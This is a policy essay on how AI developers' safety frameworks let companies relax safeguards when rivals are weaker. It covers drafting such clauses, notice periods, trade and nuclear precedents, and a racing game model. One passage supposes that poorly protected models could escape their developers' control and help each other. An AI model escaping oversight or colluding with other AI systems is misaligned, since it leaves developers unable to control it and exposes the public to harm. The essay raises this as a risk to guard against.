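None of the three clauses specifies who decides to use it. A general procedure may fill the gap. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of its foundation's board, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states only that the group "may" review the company's determinations and that the committee may oversee them.

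Anthropic's present arrangement is more definite. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. Approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is needed only if a comparison with rivals "plays a major role" in the decision, and Anthropic does not specify who judges whether it does. If the same two executives do, they can avoid the extra approval by calling the comparison minor. The board and the trust could prevent this by making that judgement themselves.

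Whoever decides must then make the third judgement, about total risk, where the companies' justification is weakest. It works best for misuse, as in Larkfield's case, but even there it needs three further conditions. Criminals must know that the less protected model exists. They must be able to switch to it easily, which may not be true of someone who uses Larkfield's app and doesn't know how to run a downloaded model. And the two models together must be no more useful to them than one alone. Williams and colleagues find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths that a criminal could combine.

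The argument fails for accidents. If a rival's chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who are thinking of suicide, a second chatbot that does the same will reach more people. Loss of control over a model is similar. If two poorly protected models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and escaped models might help each other. So a marginal-risk clause should cover only specific kinds of misuse and leave the company's other safeguards in place.

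The clause also needs to set a fixed minimum level of safeguards. OpenAI promises to remain "more protective than the other AI developer", so its minimum depends on what the rival does. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten. If OpenAI were at eight and a rival released a comparable model at three, OpenAI could go down to just above three, provided it judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. If the rival then fell to one, OpenAI's minimum would fall to just above one.

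A minimum level of protection is only useful if outsiders can tell what it is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. Nobody can tell how far OpenAI's protections have fallen without knowing what level it owed before it used the clause. A list of specific measures that will stay in place would be easier to check.

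### What the company owes, and when the departure ends

A company that used OpenAI's clause would have to acknowledge its departure publicly and publish some supporting information. Anthropic's old clause also required it to lobby for regulation. These duties help the public, but a company that meets them still keeps nearly all the money it saves by cutting its safeguards.

When Anthropic relies on an argument about marginal risk, it must now publish a comparison with its rivals that includes the benefits it sees in going ahead. But this requirement applies only if Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk. A company that called the level moderate could make the same argument without publishing the comparison or the benefits.

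The three older clauses have no end date, but Anthropic now has to justify itself again in each new Risk Report. It has promised to keep to the mitigations it describes in each report or disclose noteworthy deviations, generally in the next one. It will try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this leaves room for temporary changes that do, and it has not defined "temporary".

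### How standards could slide anyway

Even if every company made all three judgements perfectly, marginal-risk clauses could lower standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen.

Safety standards could fall suddenly. If one company, perhaps one that never promised anything, releases a dangerous model with weak protections, its competitors can use their departure clauses to avoid falling behind. Each one that does gives the others another rival to cite as a reason for weakening their own protections. Unless a government steps in, the least responsible developer then sets the standard for all the others.

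Total risk could also rise slowly. Suppose that five companies each consider a 2% increase in total risk too small to matter, that each measures its increase from the current level of risk, and that no one tracks the total. If they all make one such change a year, the total rises by about 10% in the first year and by about 35% in three. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that comparisons of this kind could lead to "risk creep".

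Each company could truthfully say that its own change made little difference, but courts do not always accept that defence. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet in some jurisdictions all five owners would be liable. A company that installed a safeguard and later removed it would have an even weaker defence, because it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

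A fixed baseline would prevent small increases in risk from adding up uncounted as one company follows another. OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed baselines elsewhere. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and one of Anthropic's thresholds uses the best models of 2023 for comparison. If a marginal-risk clause also used a fixed year, the fifth company to invoke it would have to count the increases that the first four had caused.

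Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's mitigation if that mitigation is clearly better than Anthropic's own and costs no more to introduce, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. A company that allows itself to depart from its commitments when rivals' safeguards are weak could at least accept this obligation in return.

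### Why a costly exit can keep an agreement alive

Governments have faced a similar drafting problem for decades. They promise each other low tariffs, and then a surge of imports threatens a steel town shortly before an election. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner model two governments that repeatedly set trade barriers and can't predict when their domestic industries will press them hard for protection. In the model, an agreement lasts longer if a government can leave it temporarily by accepting a penalty that both governments fixed in advance.

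Aster and Birch, the two rivals that promised three months of tests, can show why the penalty for departing matters. Suppose that if Aster openly breaks the promise, testing ends for good, and Aster eventually loses the equivalent of forty customers to the resulting accidents and distrust. At most releases, skipping the tests would gain it only ten, so it keeps its word. But occasionally an enormous contract is at stake, and skipping would gain it sixty. If the agreement permits no departures, Aster skips the tests and ends the agreement, because it still comes out twenty customers ahead.

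Now give Aster an exit.

- If it costs the equivalent of five customers, Aster pays it at every release and hardly ever tests.
- If it costs fifty, Aster never pays, because breaking the promise costs only forty.
- If it costs twenty-five, Aster tests at ordinary releases. When the enormous contract comes along, it pays twenty-five, keeps a gain of thirty-five and goes back to testing next time.

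In this example, any penalty between ten and forty would work, because it has to be larger than the everyday temptation to depart and smaller than the loss from destroying the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner add that governments are more willing to sign if they know they can get out. In their model, a government that departs bears the penalty voluntarily. The international institution only has to confirm that the government has done so, so that the others know it intends to come back.

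The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, works this way. A government may restrict imports if a surge causes or threatens serious injury to a domestic industry, but it must first investigate, hear the interested parties and publish its findings. It must also notify the other members, give the exporting countries a chance to consult, and restrict imports only as far as necessary. It should offer the exporting countries compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods. If they cannot agree within thirty days, the exporters may in many cases withdraw equivalent benefits. A safeguard can last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the government must relax it gradually if it lasts more than one. The government must then wait at least two years before protecting the same product again.

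These rules can shorten abuse even when they do not prevent it. In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30% on steel, intending to keep them for three years. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports, and President Bush withdrew the tariffs in December.

AI companies cannot copy this arrangement unchanged. An exporting country knows what a tariff costs it and can demand compensation. When an AI company lowers its safeguards, most of the danger falls on the public, who were not parties to the promise and may not know that anything has changed. Retaliation would make things worse, because if Birch punished Aster by cutting its own tests, the public would face two untested models. Time limits also help less than they do in trade, because restoring safeguards does not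 recover model weights that thieves have already copied.

The evidence also differs, because customs officers can count imports but Larkfield has to guess at its rival's hidden mitigations. Trade safeguards respond to domestic trouble, which often affects one country and not its trading partners. Because a marginal-risk clause responds to a competitor's conduct, one careless release can give every company a reason to depart from its commitments on the same day.

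Here too, a company should lose something when it departs from its commitment. Some of that loss may occur even if the clause doesn't require it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once they heard they had lost candidates over it. If so, a company that visibly drops a safeguard will lose some applicants. But the company cannot predict how many, and the public cannot check. A payment with a receipt is easier to confirm, and the money can go towards reducing the danger that the departure creates.

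### A weak clause rewritten

Suppose Larkfield has borrowed Anthropic's 2024 clause and put it into plainer words:

> If another developer has passed or is about to pass one of our capability thresholds without safeguards equivalent to ours, we may lower our safeguards, because doing so would add little risk. We will acknowledge the overall risk and urge the government to act.

The new version could begin with a narrower trigger:

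> We may use this clause only after another developer has released a model that gives the public the same dangerous help ours would give without its filters.

Larkfield can no longer act on a rumour about a rival's plans. The wording also covers only one kind of dangerous help, so a rival's general capability does not justify a departure.

> An outside evaluator must test both models by the same methods, ask the other developer about protections that testing cannot reveal, and publish its conclusion. If the evaluator cannot tell whose protections are weaker, we will keep ours as they are.

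The old clause left Larkfield alone to judge its competitor. Under the new clause, the competitor may refuse to answer the evaluator. If it does, its refusal becomes public, and Larkfield keeps its filters unless the other evidence is strong enough.

> We may relax only our filters against that misuse. We will not relax the security of our weights, our monitoring of the model's own actions or our protections for vulnerable users.

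This limits the exception to the one case in which the companies' argument is reasonably good. There is little point in guarding weights if an equally capable model is free to download, as Google DeepMind might argue, but a thief may want Larkfield's model for an ability the free one lacks.

> Our filters will remain stronger than the other developer's and will always include the measures listed in Annex A. We will measure the extra risk against the models available on 1 January 2026 and count every earlier use of such a clause, by us or anyone else.

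The annex stops one reckless company from causing Larkfield to lower its standards all the way to that company's level. The fixed date stops small increases from becoming part of the baseline. Larkfield won't know about every departure by its competitors, but it can count the ones they have disclosed.

> The safety committee of our board will decide. Nobody responsible for sales may vote, and the committee will publish its reasons and any dissent.

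A published dissent would tell outsiders if the evidence had failed to convince one of the few people who saw all of it.

> While the departure lasts, we will pay a tenth of the model's revenue to independent work on defences against the same misuse, and we will publish the receipts.

For a clause about viruses, the money could pay for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A tenth is only a placeholder. Larkfield should set the figure high enough that it would not use the clause just to save the cost of running filters, but low enough that the managers would not prefer to abandon the policy. They should choose the figure before they know which product it will affect.

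> The departure ends after ninety days, or earlier if the other developer strengthens its protections. The committee may renew it after a new test, and the payment doubles with each renewal.

A strict limit on renewals would suit trade agreements better than AI commitments. If the rival's weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model, so a strict limit might force Larkfield to restore filters that protect almost no one. A rising payment lets the exception continue for a while but makes it a poor substitute for a permanent rule. If the filters have become useless, Larkfield should openly propose changing the rule.

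> We will not change this clause while we are using it. Any other change will take effect only after a full notice period.

Without this last provision, the others might not matter, because a company that can rewrite its promise overnight for free has no reason to pay for an exception. Larkfield's board could still vote to delete the clause, but it would have to do so publicly and then wait.

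## Setting the notice: when, to whom and with what reasons

Larkfield's rewritten clause ends with a promise to change nothing until a full notice period has passed. That promise means little until Larkfield says how long the period lasts, what starts it and who receives the notice. In the earlier example, Larkfield announced on 1 May that outsiders would test its next model for two weeks instead of four, and it gave two weeks' notice of the change. Whether that is enough notice depends on what anyone could do in that time.

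### Before, at or after the departure

If Larkfield publishes its notice on 1 May, a hospital that planned to use the model can postpone. The testers can say whether they are short of staff, and another testing firm might lend some, in which case Larkfield would no longer need the exception. If the notice comes out with the model on 15 May, the hospital can still decide to wait, but nobody can prevent the release. If it comes out in August, readers can only judge whether Larkfield was right and how far to trust its next promise.

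Late notice can still lead to a better rule, as it did when Anthropic lengthened its testing interval. And sometimes a company can't give advance notice, such as when it must immediately replace a model that has a serious security flaw. A drafter can allow same-day notice for emergencies if the commitment defines an emergency as a situation in which waiting would endanger people. A rival's launch date would not qualify, because waiting would cost Larkfield only money.

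Permanent changes need the longest notice, because people may have relied on the old promise for years. Anthropic could have published the nearly final draft of version 3.0 when it shared that draft with staff, at least three months before the policy took effect.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban treaty. Until they had a treaty, each government was bound only by its own promise, much as an AI company is when it makes a voluntary commitment.

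The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the moratorium began. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower said this freed the United States from any obligation, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped testing. In 1959 the United States extended its suspension to the end of the year. TIME reported that the United States told Britain before announcing the decision, and that Britain promptly made the same extension. The Soviet Union announced the next day that it would not resume testing until another country did.

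Two days before the American testing suspension ran out, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the country free to resume tests. He promised not to do so "without announcing our intention in advance of any resumption". He did not say how far in advance, so an announcement on the morning of a test would have kept the promise. He also said that weapon research, development and laboratory experiments would continue, so the promise covered only the tests themselves. The Soviet Union had not promised any notice.

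At 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August 1961, the Soviet news agency TASS broadcast that the country was resuming nuclear tests. The American government knew of the decision beforehand only through intelligence channels, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that evening, and the White House replied at about 9 p.m. The first Soviet explosion came on 1 September. Neither the United States nor Britain had resumed testing, although France had begun testing in 1960, having never joined the moratorium.

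Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, well before the broadcast. American intelligence analysts gave that estimate on 7 September in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), which the State Department later published. Preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months, in case the leaders decided to go ahead. The analysts inferred the date and did not yet know what the new tests were for. But even if the date is wrong, the work must have started well before the announcement, because nobody can prepare a long series of nuclear tests in two days.

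The analysts also thought that Soviet leaders had timed the announcement carefully. Leaders of neutral countries were about to meet in Belgrade and would probably have opposed new tests by either side. By announcing two days before the conference, the Soviet Union avoided defying a formal condemnation, and it could lobby the delegates once they arrived. It may also have hurried the announcement because the West had made new proposals at the test-ban talks that neutral governments would have liked. If the analysts were right, Soviet leaders timed the notice to limit objections.

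President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, according to a chronology in the advocacy group ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents. The first American test, a small one, took place on 15 September. By then the United States had detected and announced ten Soviet tests, three of them in the megaton range. The White House statement on the American test, archived by The American Presidency Project, said the Soviet Union had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". TASS had given a warning, but it was too short for anyone to change the decision or catch up.

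The damage was limited. The intelligence analysts thought it very unlikely that the new tests could produce usable weapons within the next few months. Having only two days' notice might have mattered even less if the other side had been able to watch the preparations at the test sites. It could not, so the Soviet Union kept nearly all the advantage of surprise.

An AI company can do the same thing without meaning to. Suppose Larkfield's managers decide in February to shorten the May test. They cancel half the testers' booking and sign contracts that promise customers the model on 15 May. When the notice appears on 1 May, anyone who objects is asking Larkfield to break those contracts. Two weeks' notice in February, before the managers cancelled or signed anything, would have been more useful than two months' notice afterwards.

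The notice period should therefore begin only when Larkfield publishes the notice, and Larkfield should promise not to take any step that would be expensive to reverse until the period ends. The notice should also give the date of the decision. Outsiders can't check that date by themselves, but Larkfield could show the minutes of the meeting to an outside evaluator, who could report if, for example, the minutes are from February and the notice is from May.

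### Three months' notice in the treaties

Later treaties set a fixed notice period instead of requiring notice only "in advance". The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A country may withdraw from either treaty if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give every other party three months' notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires the country to notify the United Nations Security Council and to identify the events.

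Three months' notice gives other governments time to negotiate or begin their own preparations, although a country can still prepare secretly before it gives notice. A country that tests in the second week of the notice period has plainly broken the treaty. When the Soviet Union gave two days' notice, it broke no rule about notice because none existed.

North Korea has shown how a notice period can help and how a government can evade it. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and argued that it had to wait only one more day because it had served the rest of the period in 1993. A company's policy should therefore make a suspended notice lapse, so that a later departure needs a new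 notice.

Three months' notice would suit a permanent change to an AI company's policy, but it would make no sense for Larkfield's shortened test, because the company could finish the missing two weeks of testing long before the notice ran out. Notice of a single departure has to be shorter than the delay the company wants to avoid, or run while the company does other necessary work. Larkfield's two-week notice would meet the second condition if the managers decided on 30 April, because it would run while the testers did what testing they could.

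### What British companies write when they have to explain themselves

British company boards have the longest experience of disclosed departures. Since 1992, companies listed in London have worked under a governance code that lets them "comply or explain". A company may depart from a provision, such as the one against the same person being both chair and chief executive, but it must say so in its annual report and give its reasons. Shareholders then decide whether the reasons are good enough. These explanations are good evidence of what companies write when nobody prescribes the content, though they reveal little about advance notice because they come after the fact.

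Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. They found that compliance rose but that companies often used standard explanations when they departed. An earlier version, *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), covers eight provisions and 1,286 annual reports. It found that the share of companies departing from at least one provision fell from more than 90% in 1998 to 44% in 2004.

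The companies gave no explanation for 17% of the departures, although the code required one. The researchers sorted the explanations for the rest by whether they contained specific facts about the company that a reader could verify. They counted it as a good explanation when BBA said it had not appointed a senior independent director because three non-executive directors had joined within the past year and the board wanted time to settle. Other explanations lacked such facts. Reuters, which had not appointed a senior independent director either, considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present", and Rentokil Initial believed that its directors' long contracts were "in the best interests of the company".

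In a given year, about ten companies in a hundred departed from a typical provision. Of those ten, two gave no reason, six gave an unconvincing one and two gave a specific one. The researchers did not judge whether the specific reasons made business sense, so the share of departing companies with a sound reason may be lower than two in ten.

Companies also seldom improved their explanations. Most repeated the same one every year until they suddenly complied. Arcot (2007), in *Essays in Corporate Finance*, suggests that they were simply choosing whether to comply, instead of adapting to their circumstances as the code intended. Companies that stopped complying with a provision they had once followed gave the worst explanations. Apart from temporary cases, such as the sudden departure of a chief executive, the study found only one that gave a specific, verifiable reason. This is a reason to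 doubt that AI companies will explain why they have weakened a promise.

The habit persisted in 2012, when a survey by the accountants Grant Thornton found that two-thirds of the 73 companies that had departed from the code for two years running had not changed a word of their explanations (FM Magazine, *Corporate governance improves slowly in the UK, research shows*).

Investors could have demanded better explanations. Arcot and colleagues compared two imaginary portfolios. One held companies that either complied or gave specific reasons for not complying, and the other held companies that did neither. The first returned 5% more a year, or over 12% more after adjusting for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. If investors had been reading the explanations closely, they would have bought the first group and sold the second until most of the gap closed. The researchers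 did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while, so the true gap may be smaller. Companies that explain themselves badly may also be badly run in other ways, in which case better explanations would not help their shareholders.

When shareholders did act, they usually acted late and demanded compliance. The supermarket Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions. In its 2004 report, the company acknowledged that it had no non-executive directors and said little more than that its directors reviewed the matter regularly. Shareholders apparently tolerated this while the business did well. Then Morrison bought a rival, Safeway, and issued four profit warnings in quick succession, the first in its 106-year history. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

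The opposite problem is that readers distrust every departure. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees the code, warned in March that investors and their advisers had come to view departures with suspicion, and that companies therefore declare full compliance even when a different arrangement would serve their shareholders better (FRC, 2026). *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), the guidance it published that day, adds that several companies had claimed full compliance when they had clearly departed from the code.

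The number of departures disclosed in the FRC's yearly samples of 100 companies fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025, according to its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). Part of the fall may have come from a provision on executives' pensions, which used to attract many explanations but attracted only three in 2025. The number of disclosed departures rose to 39 in the first review under a new version of the code, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). Nearly all the companies in the latest sample named the provisions they had departed from, but the FRC still thought the explanations could be better, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026).

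The FRC would like investors to read a well-explained departure as a sign of good governance, but that would be too generous to an AI company. A small company may be better off with an unusual board, and its own shareholders bear most of the loss if it is wrong, whereas much of any harm from Larkfield halving a safety test would fall on other people. The warning about suspicion still applies, though. If journalists and customers treat an announced departure as harshly as a concealed one, Larkfield's managers will learn not to announce departures.

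### Who should receive the notice

Shareholders had the right to judge the British explanations, but no particular shareholder was responsible for responding to them. A notice addressed only to the public has the same weakness. Customers, employees and researchers can read it, and some of them will know things the company doesn't, but they may all assume that somebody else is reading it. They also can't examine evidence that the company has to keep secret.

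A regulator can examine secret evidence and may be able to stop the departure if the law allows it. It often has no such power over a purely voluntary promise, and it may lack the staff. California's law requires large developers to publish a changed framework and a justification within thirty days, but they can still do this after making the change. An outside evaluator usually can't stop the departure either, but it may be the only recipient that knows enough to judge whether the stated reason is true.

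Rivals will read any public notice, and it may tempt them to cut their own tests. Larkfield could avoid that by not publishing, but then the people at risk would not know. If it told only its rivals, the companies would appear to be colluding.

The most useful arrangement is probably to publish the notice and name one recipient who must answer it. Larkfield could send the notice and its evidence to its evaluator a few days early, as the United States told Britain before announcing its decision in 1959, and then publish the notice and the evaluator's reply together. Even if the reply were only a paragraph long, Larkfield would find it harder to write that a shorter test was "in the best interests of the company" if it knew that an expert's comment would appear on the same page.

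### When the full notice has to be secret

Suppose Larkfield has promised that nobody can copy its model's weights unless two employees approve. In June it discovers a fault that lets certain employees copy them alone, and the repair will take six weeks. Larkfield is falling short of its promise, but a thief could learn from a full public notice whom to bribe and how long the opportunity would last.

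British companies have a milder version of this problem. Their directors must now state in the annual report whether the company's most important controls are effective, and many of those controls protect computer systems. The FRC has advised companies not to disclose in these reports the specific technical controls they use to prevent or limit cyber harm, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026). Readers still get the directors' conclusion, and the directors remain responsible for it.

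Larkfield could divide its notice in the same way. In the public part, it would name the security rule it is not fully meeting and give a date by which it expects to comply. The confidential part, describing the fault and the temporary protections, would go to an evaluator or government body with the expertise to judge them.

Sometimes even the public part would be dangerous, because thieves would learn from it that Larkfield was currently vulnerable. The company could then keep the whole notice secret until it repairs the fault, but only up to a fixed limit, since otherwise it might put off disclosure indefinitely. Researchers who find flaws in other people's software often follow a similar rule. They tell the maker privately and publish after a set period, commonly ninety days, whether or not the maker has finished the repair.

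A company might also want secrecy just to avoid embarrassment, so the recipient should decide whether it is necessary. Under the Seoul commitments, the company decides what is too sensitive to publish. Arcot and colleagues consider a similar excuse, that a company might say little in its annual report because it had already explained itself privately to its major shareholders. They answer that a company with genuine reasons could print them at no significant extra cost. Companies could do the same for most AI departures, since revealing a shortage of testers or a decision to release a model early would not help an attacker. Only the details that would help one need to stay in the confidential part, and the recipient should be free to tell the public if it thinks the company is hiding anything else.

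### What the notice must contain

The FRC's guidance has a checklist for explanations. A company should name the provision and describe the background, give a convincing reason for the alternative it has chosen, set out the risks and what it is doing about them, and say whether and when it will comply. It should do this in language readers can understand. The FRC also objects to statements that a company has complied "except as set out below", because readers then often have to search the whole report for the exception.

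An AI company should add evidence to the list. Shareholders can usually check for themselves whether one person is both chair and chief executive, but they can't see how far a safety test has progressed. Larkfield's notice of 1 May might then look like the right-hand column below.

| Part of the notice | Wording that says little | Wording that others can check |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | "We are adjusting our testing process." | "We are departing from section 4, which requires four weeks of outside testing before release." |
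| The reason | "This is in the best interests of our users." | "Two of the testers' five staff have left. On 30 April we decided to go ahead with the other three." |
| The evidence | "We are confident that the model is safe." | "We attach the testers' own account of what they can finish by 15 May. It will not include the tests on chemical weapons." |
| The substitute protections | "Strong safeguards remain in place." | "Until those tests are complete, the model will refuse all questions about making toxic chemicals." |
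| The end date | "We will keep our approach under review." | "The testers will finish by 29 May. If they do not, we will withdraw the model until they have." |

The end date is the easiest part to leave vague. The FRC's 2025 review offers a model explanation from a board that was due an outside assessment of its performance in 2021. The board explains that so many directors had changed that an outside assessment would have been of limited use, and it describes its internal assessments in 2022, 2023 and 2024. That is far more informative than most of the explanations in the earlier study. But the board promises only to decide during 2025 what kind of assessment to hold next, so three years after the deadline, readers still don't know when, or whether, an outside assessment will happen. Larkfield should give the date when it will meet the rule again and say what it will do if it misses that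 date.

The substitute protections should also address the risk that the departure creates. If Larkfield has not tested whether its model helps people make chemical weapons, refusing questions about toxic chemicals is a relevant protection, even though it will block some legitimate questions from chemists. Extra spending on cybersecurity would be welcome but would not make up for the missing test.

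### Two changes that outsiders had to find

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic updated its policy, and about a week later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the policy still did not define ASL-4, the next level up, in the way the company had promised in 2023.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". A revision in October 2024 had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define future levels in advance. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, saying that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change and the board must approve it, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did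 set capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to the article, however, the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and these were still missing.

Anthropic had disclosed the change where few people would find it. The company's page of past versions described the major revisions without explicitly mentioning that this promise had been dropped. A marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did discuss it, but the article acknowledged that copy only in an update after publication, so even a reporter investigating this promise had apparently overlooked it. By the FRC's standard, Anthropic's summary should have named the old promise and said the company was withdrawing it. One sentence in October 2024 would have been enough, and people could then have argued about the change seven months before it affected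 a model.

The 14 May policy also narrowed a security standard, days before Opus 4 came out. A binding three-month notice period would have required Anthropic to meet the older standard, delay the model, or announce an exception. Any of these would have made the change much easier to notice.

The other case involved commitments that Anthropic and other companies made to the White House in July 2023. Around the beginning of March 2025, Anthropic removed several of them from the section of its website on its safety work. They included pledges to share information about managing AI risks with industry and government, and to research bias and discrimination. Pledges about AI-generated sexual images remained. Anthropic appears to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, and the change came to light because the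 Midas Project, a watchdog group, spotted it.

*Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. If so, Anthropic may have changed its web page without departing from any commitment. But the president who had obtained the pledges had just left office, and Anthropic had removed only some of them from the page. Readers could reasonably suspect that the company had dropped the ones it no longer wanted, and Clark's assurance did not explain why it had removed those in particular.

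A company can easily prevent this kind of dispute by promising that each commitment stays in force until a dated notice withdraws it by name, and by keeping every old version at a permanent address. If Anthropic had made that promise, the missing text would not have affected its commitments, and nobody would have needed to ask Clark whether they still applied.

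## Working out how rivals will respond to a departure

A company's competitors also read its notices, and how quickly they respond largely determines whether a departure benefits the company. The figures below are invented, but they show how to do the calculation.

Suppose Aster is thinking of dropping the safety tests that it and Birch have both promised to run.

- Each week that Aster is ahead of Birch is worth 10 to Aster, perhaps in millions of dollars.
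- Birch needs six weeks to react once it knows what Aster is doing.
- If Aster departs in secret, Birch takes four weeks to find out.
- Birch's reaction ends the two companies' mutual restraint, which costs Aster 50.

| What Aster does | Weeks ahead | Gain from the lead | Cost of ending restraint | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departs in secret | 4 + 6 = 10 | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| Announces on the day it departs | 6 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
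| Announces four weeks ahead | 6 − 4 = 2 | 20 | 50 | −30 |

Aster nets zero if it keeps its promise. If it departs, it gains if it can announce the change on the day, breaks even if it must give one week's notice, and loses if it must give four weeks' notice.

Four weeks' notice makes an honest departure unprofitable, but it also gives Aster a strong reason to be dishonest. By skipping the notice, Aster turns a loss of 30 into a gain of 50, so concealment is worth 80. If Aster is going to depart anyway, perhaps because it can't find enough testers, it will give notice only if the expected penalty for concealment exceeds 80. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. Birch will discover the departure sooner or later, but may not be able to prove that Aster hid it on purpose. If the chance of proof is one in two, the penalty has to exceed 160.

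A smaller penalty is enough to deter a company that is also willing to keep its promise. Any expected penalty above 50 would make a secret departure worse for Aster than keeping its promise. But companies sometimes have to depart, and a drafter who wants them to do so openly needs the larger figure.

The 80 comes from four weeks of secrecy and four weeks of notice, at 10 a week. Each week that a drafter adds to the notice period, up to the six weeks Birch needs, therefore raises the necessary penalty by another 10. A long notice period without a matching penalty may mainly encourage companies not to disclose their departures.

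The outcome also depends on how fast Birch reacts. If Birch needed twelve weeks, Aster would still be ahead for eight weeks after giving four weeks' notice, and would net 30. If Birch needed only one week, Aster would lose 40 even if it announced its departure on the day, so advance notice would hardly be needed as a deterrent.

This calculation assumes that Aster benefits from mutual restraint and that Birch will end it. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how dangerous racing is and how much each company loses when the other gets ahead.

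### A game of racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, worked out how two firms that care only about profit would respond to each other's departures. They model this as a game in the mathematical sense, in which each firm's result depends on what both firms do.

Each of two firms can set its speed of development at any moment, anywhere from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Safety research raises a safety threshold at a steady speed g, between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as that firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm is ahead. If both firms start at the threshold, they can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing at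 speed g.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at a rate of e^(αA − βB), where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger, both firms earn more if they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r because it would rather have the money now.

Suppose that both firms start on the threshold, and that racing brings a constant risk of disaster, h. For each dollar of present profit, the two plans are worth:

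- **pacing together forever:** 1/(r − g(α − β)), because profits grow slowly and safely
- **racing together forever:** 1/(r − (α − β) + h), because profits grow faster but may end at any time

With r = 0.6, α − β = 0.5 and g = 0.4, pacing is worth 1/(0.6 − 0.2), or 2.5. Racing is worth 1/(0.1 + h), which is also 2.5 when h is 0.3. With time measured in years, that means about a 26% chance of disaster each year. At any lower risk, these firms would rather race together than pace together. The figures are illustrative, but they show how much danger may be needed before profit alone favours restraint. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted society's losses.

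Each firm controls only its own speed, so the plan both prefer may not be the one they follow. The paper therefore looks for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. There are two cutoffs. When risk is constant, the lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), is the point where the two plans tie, which is 0.3 here. The upper one is (1 − g)α, which is 0.6 if α is 1 and β is 0.5.

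**Below 0.3, only racing lasts.** A firm that races gets at least as much as it would if both firms raced, whatever its rival does. Permanent pacing is worth less than that, so neither firm has a reason to accept it.

**Between 0.3 and 0.6, both racing and pacing are equilibria.** At 0.4, for instance, pacing is worth 2.5 to each firm and racing only 2.0. Yet if Aster expects Birch to race no matter what, Aster does best to race too, so both firms can end up with the worse result without either making a mistake.

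**Above 0.6, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.** The danger is high enough that a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses more profit growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that drops from full speed to g gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its profits. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − g)β of that growth, because the rival takes sales from it more slowly.

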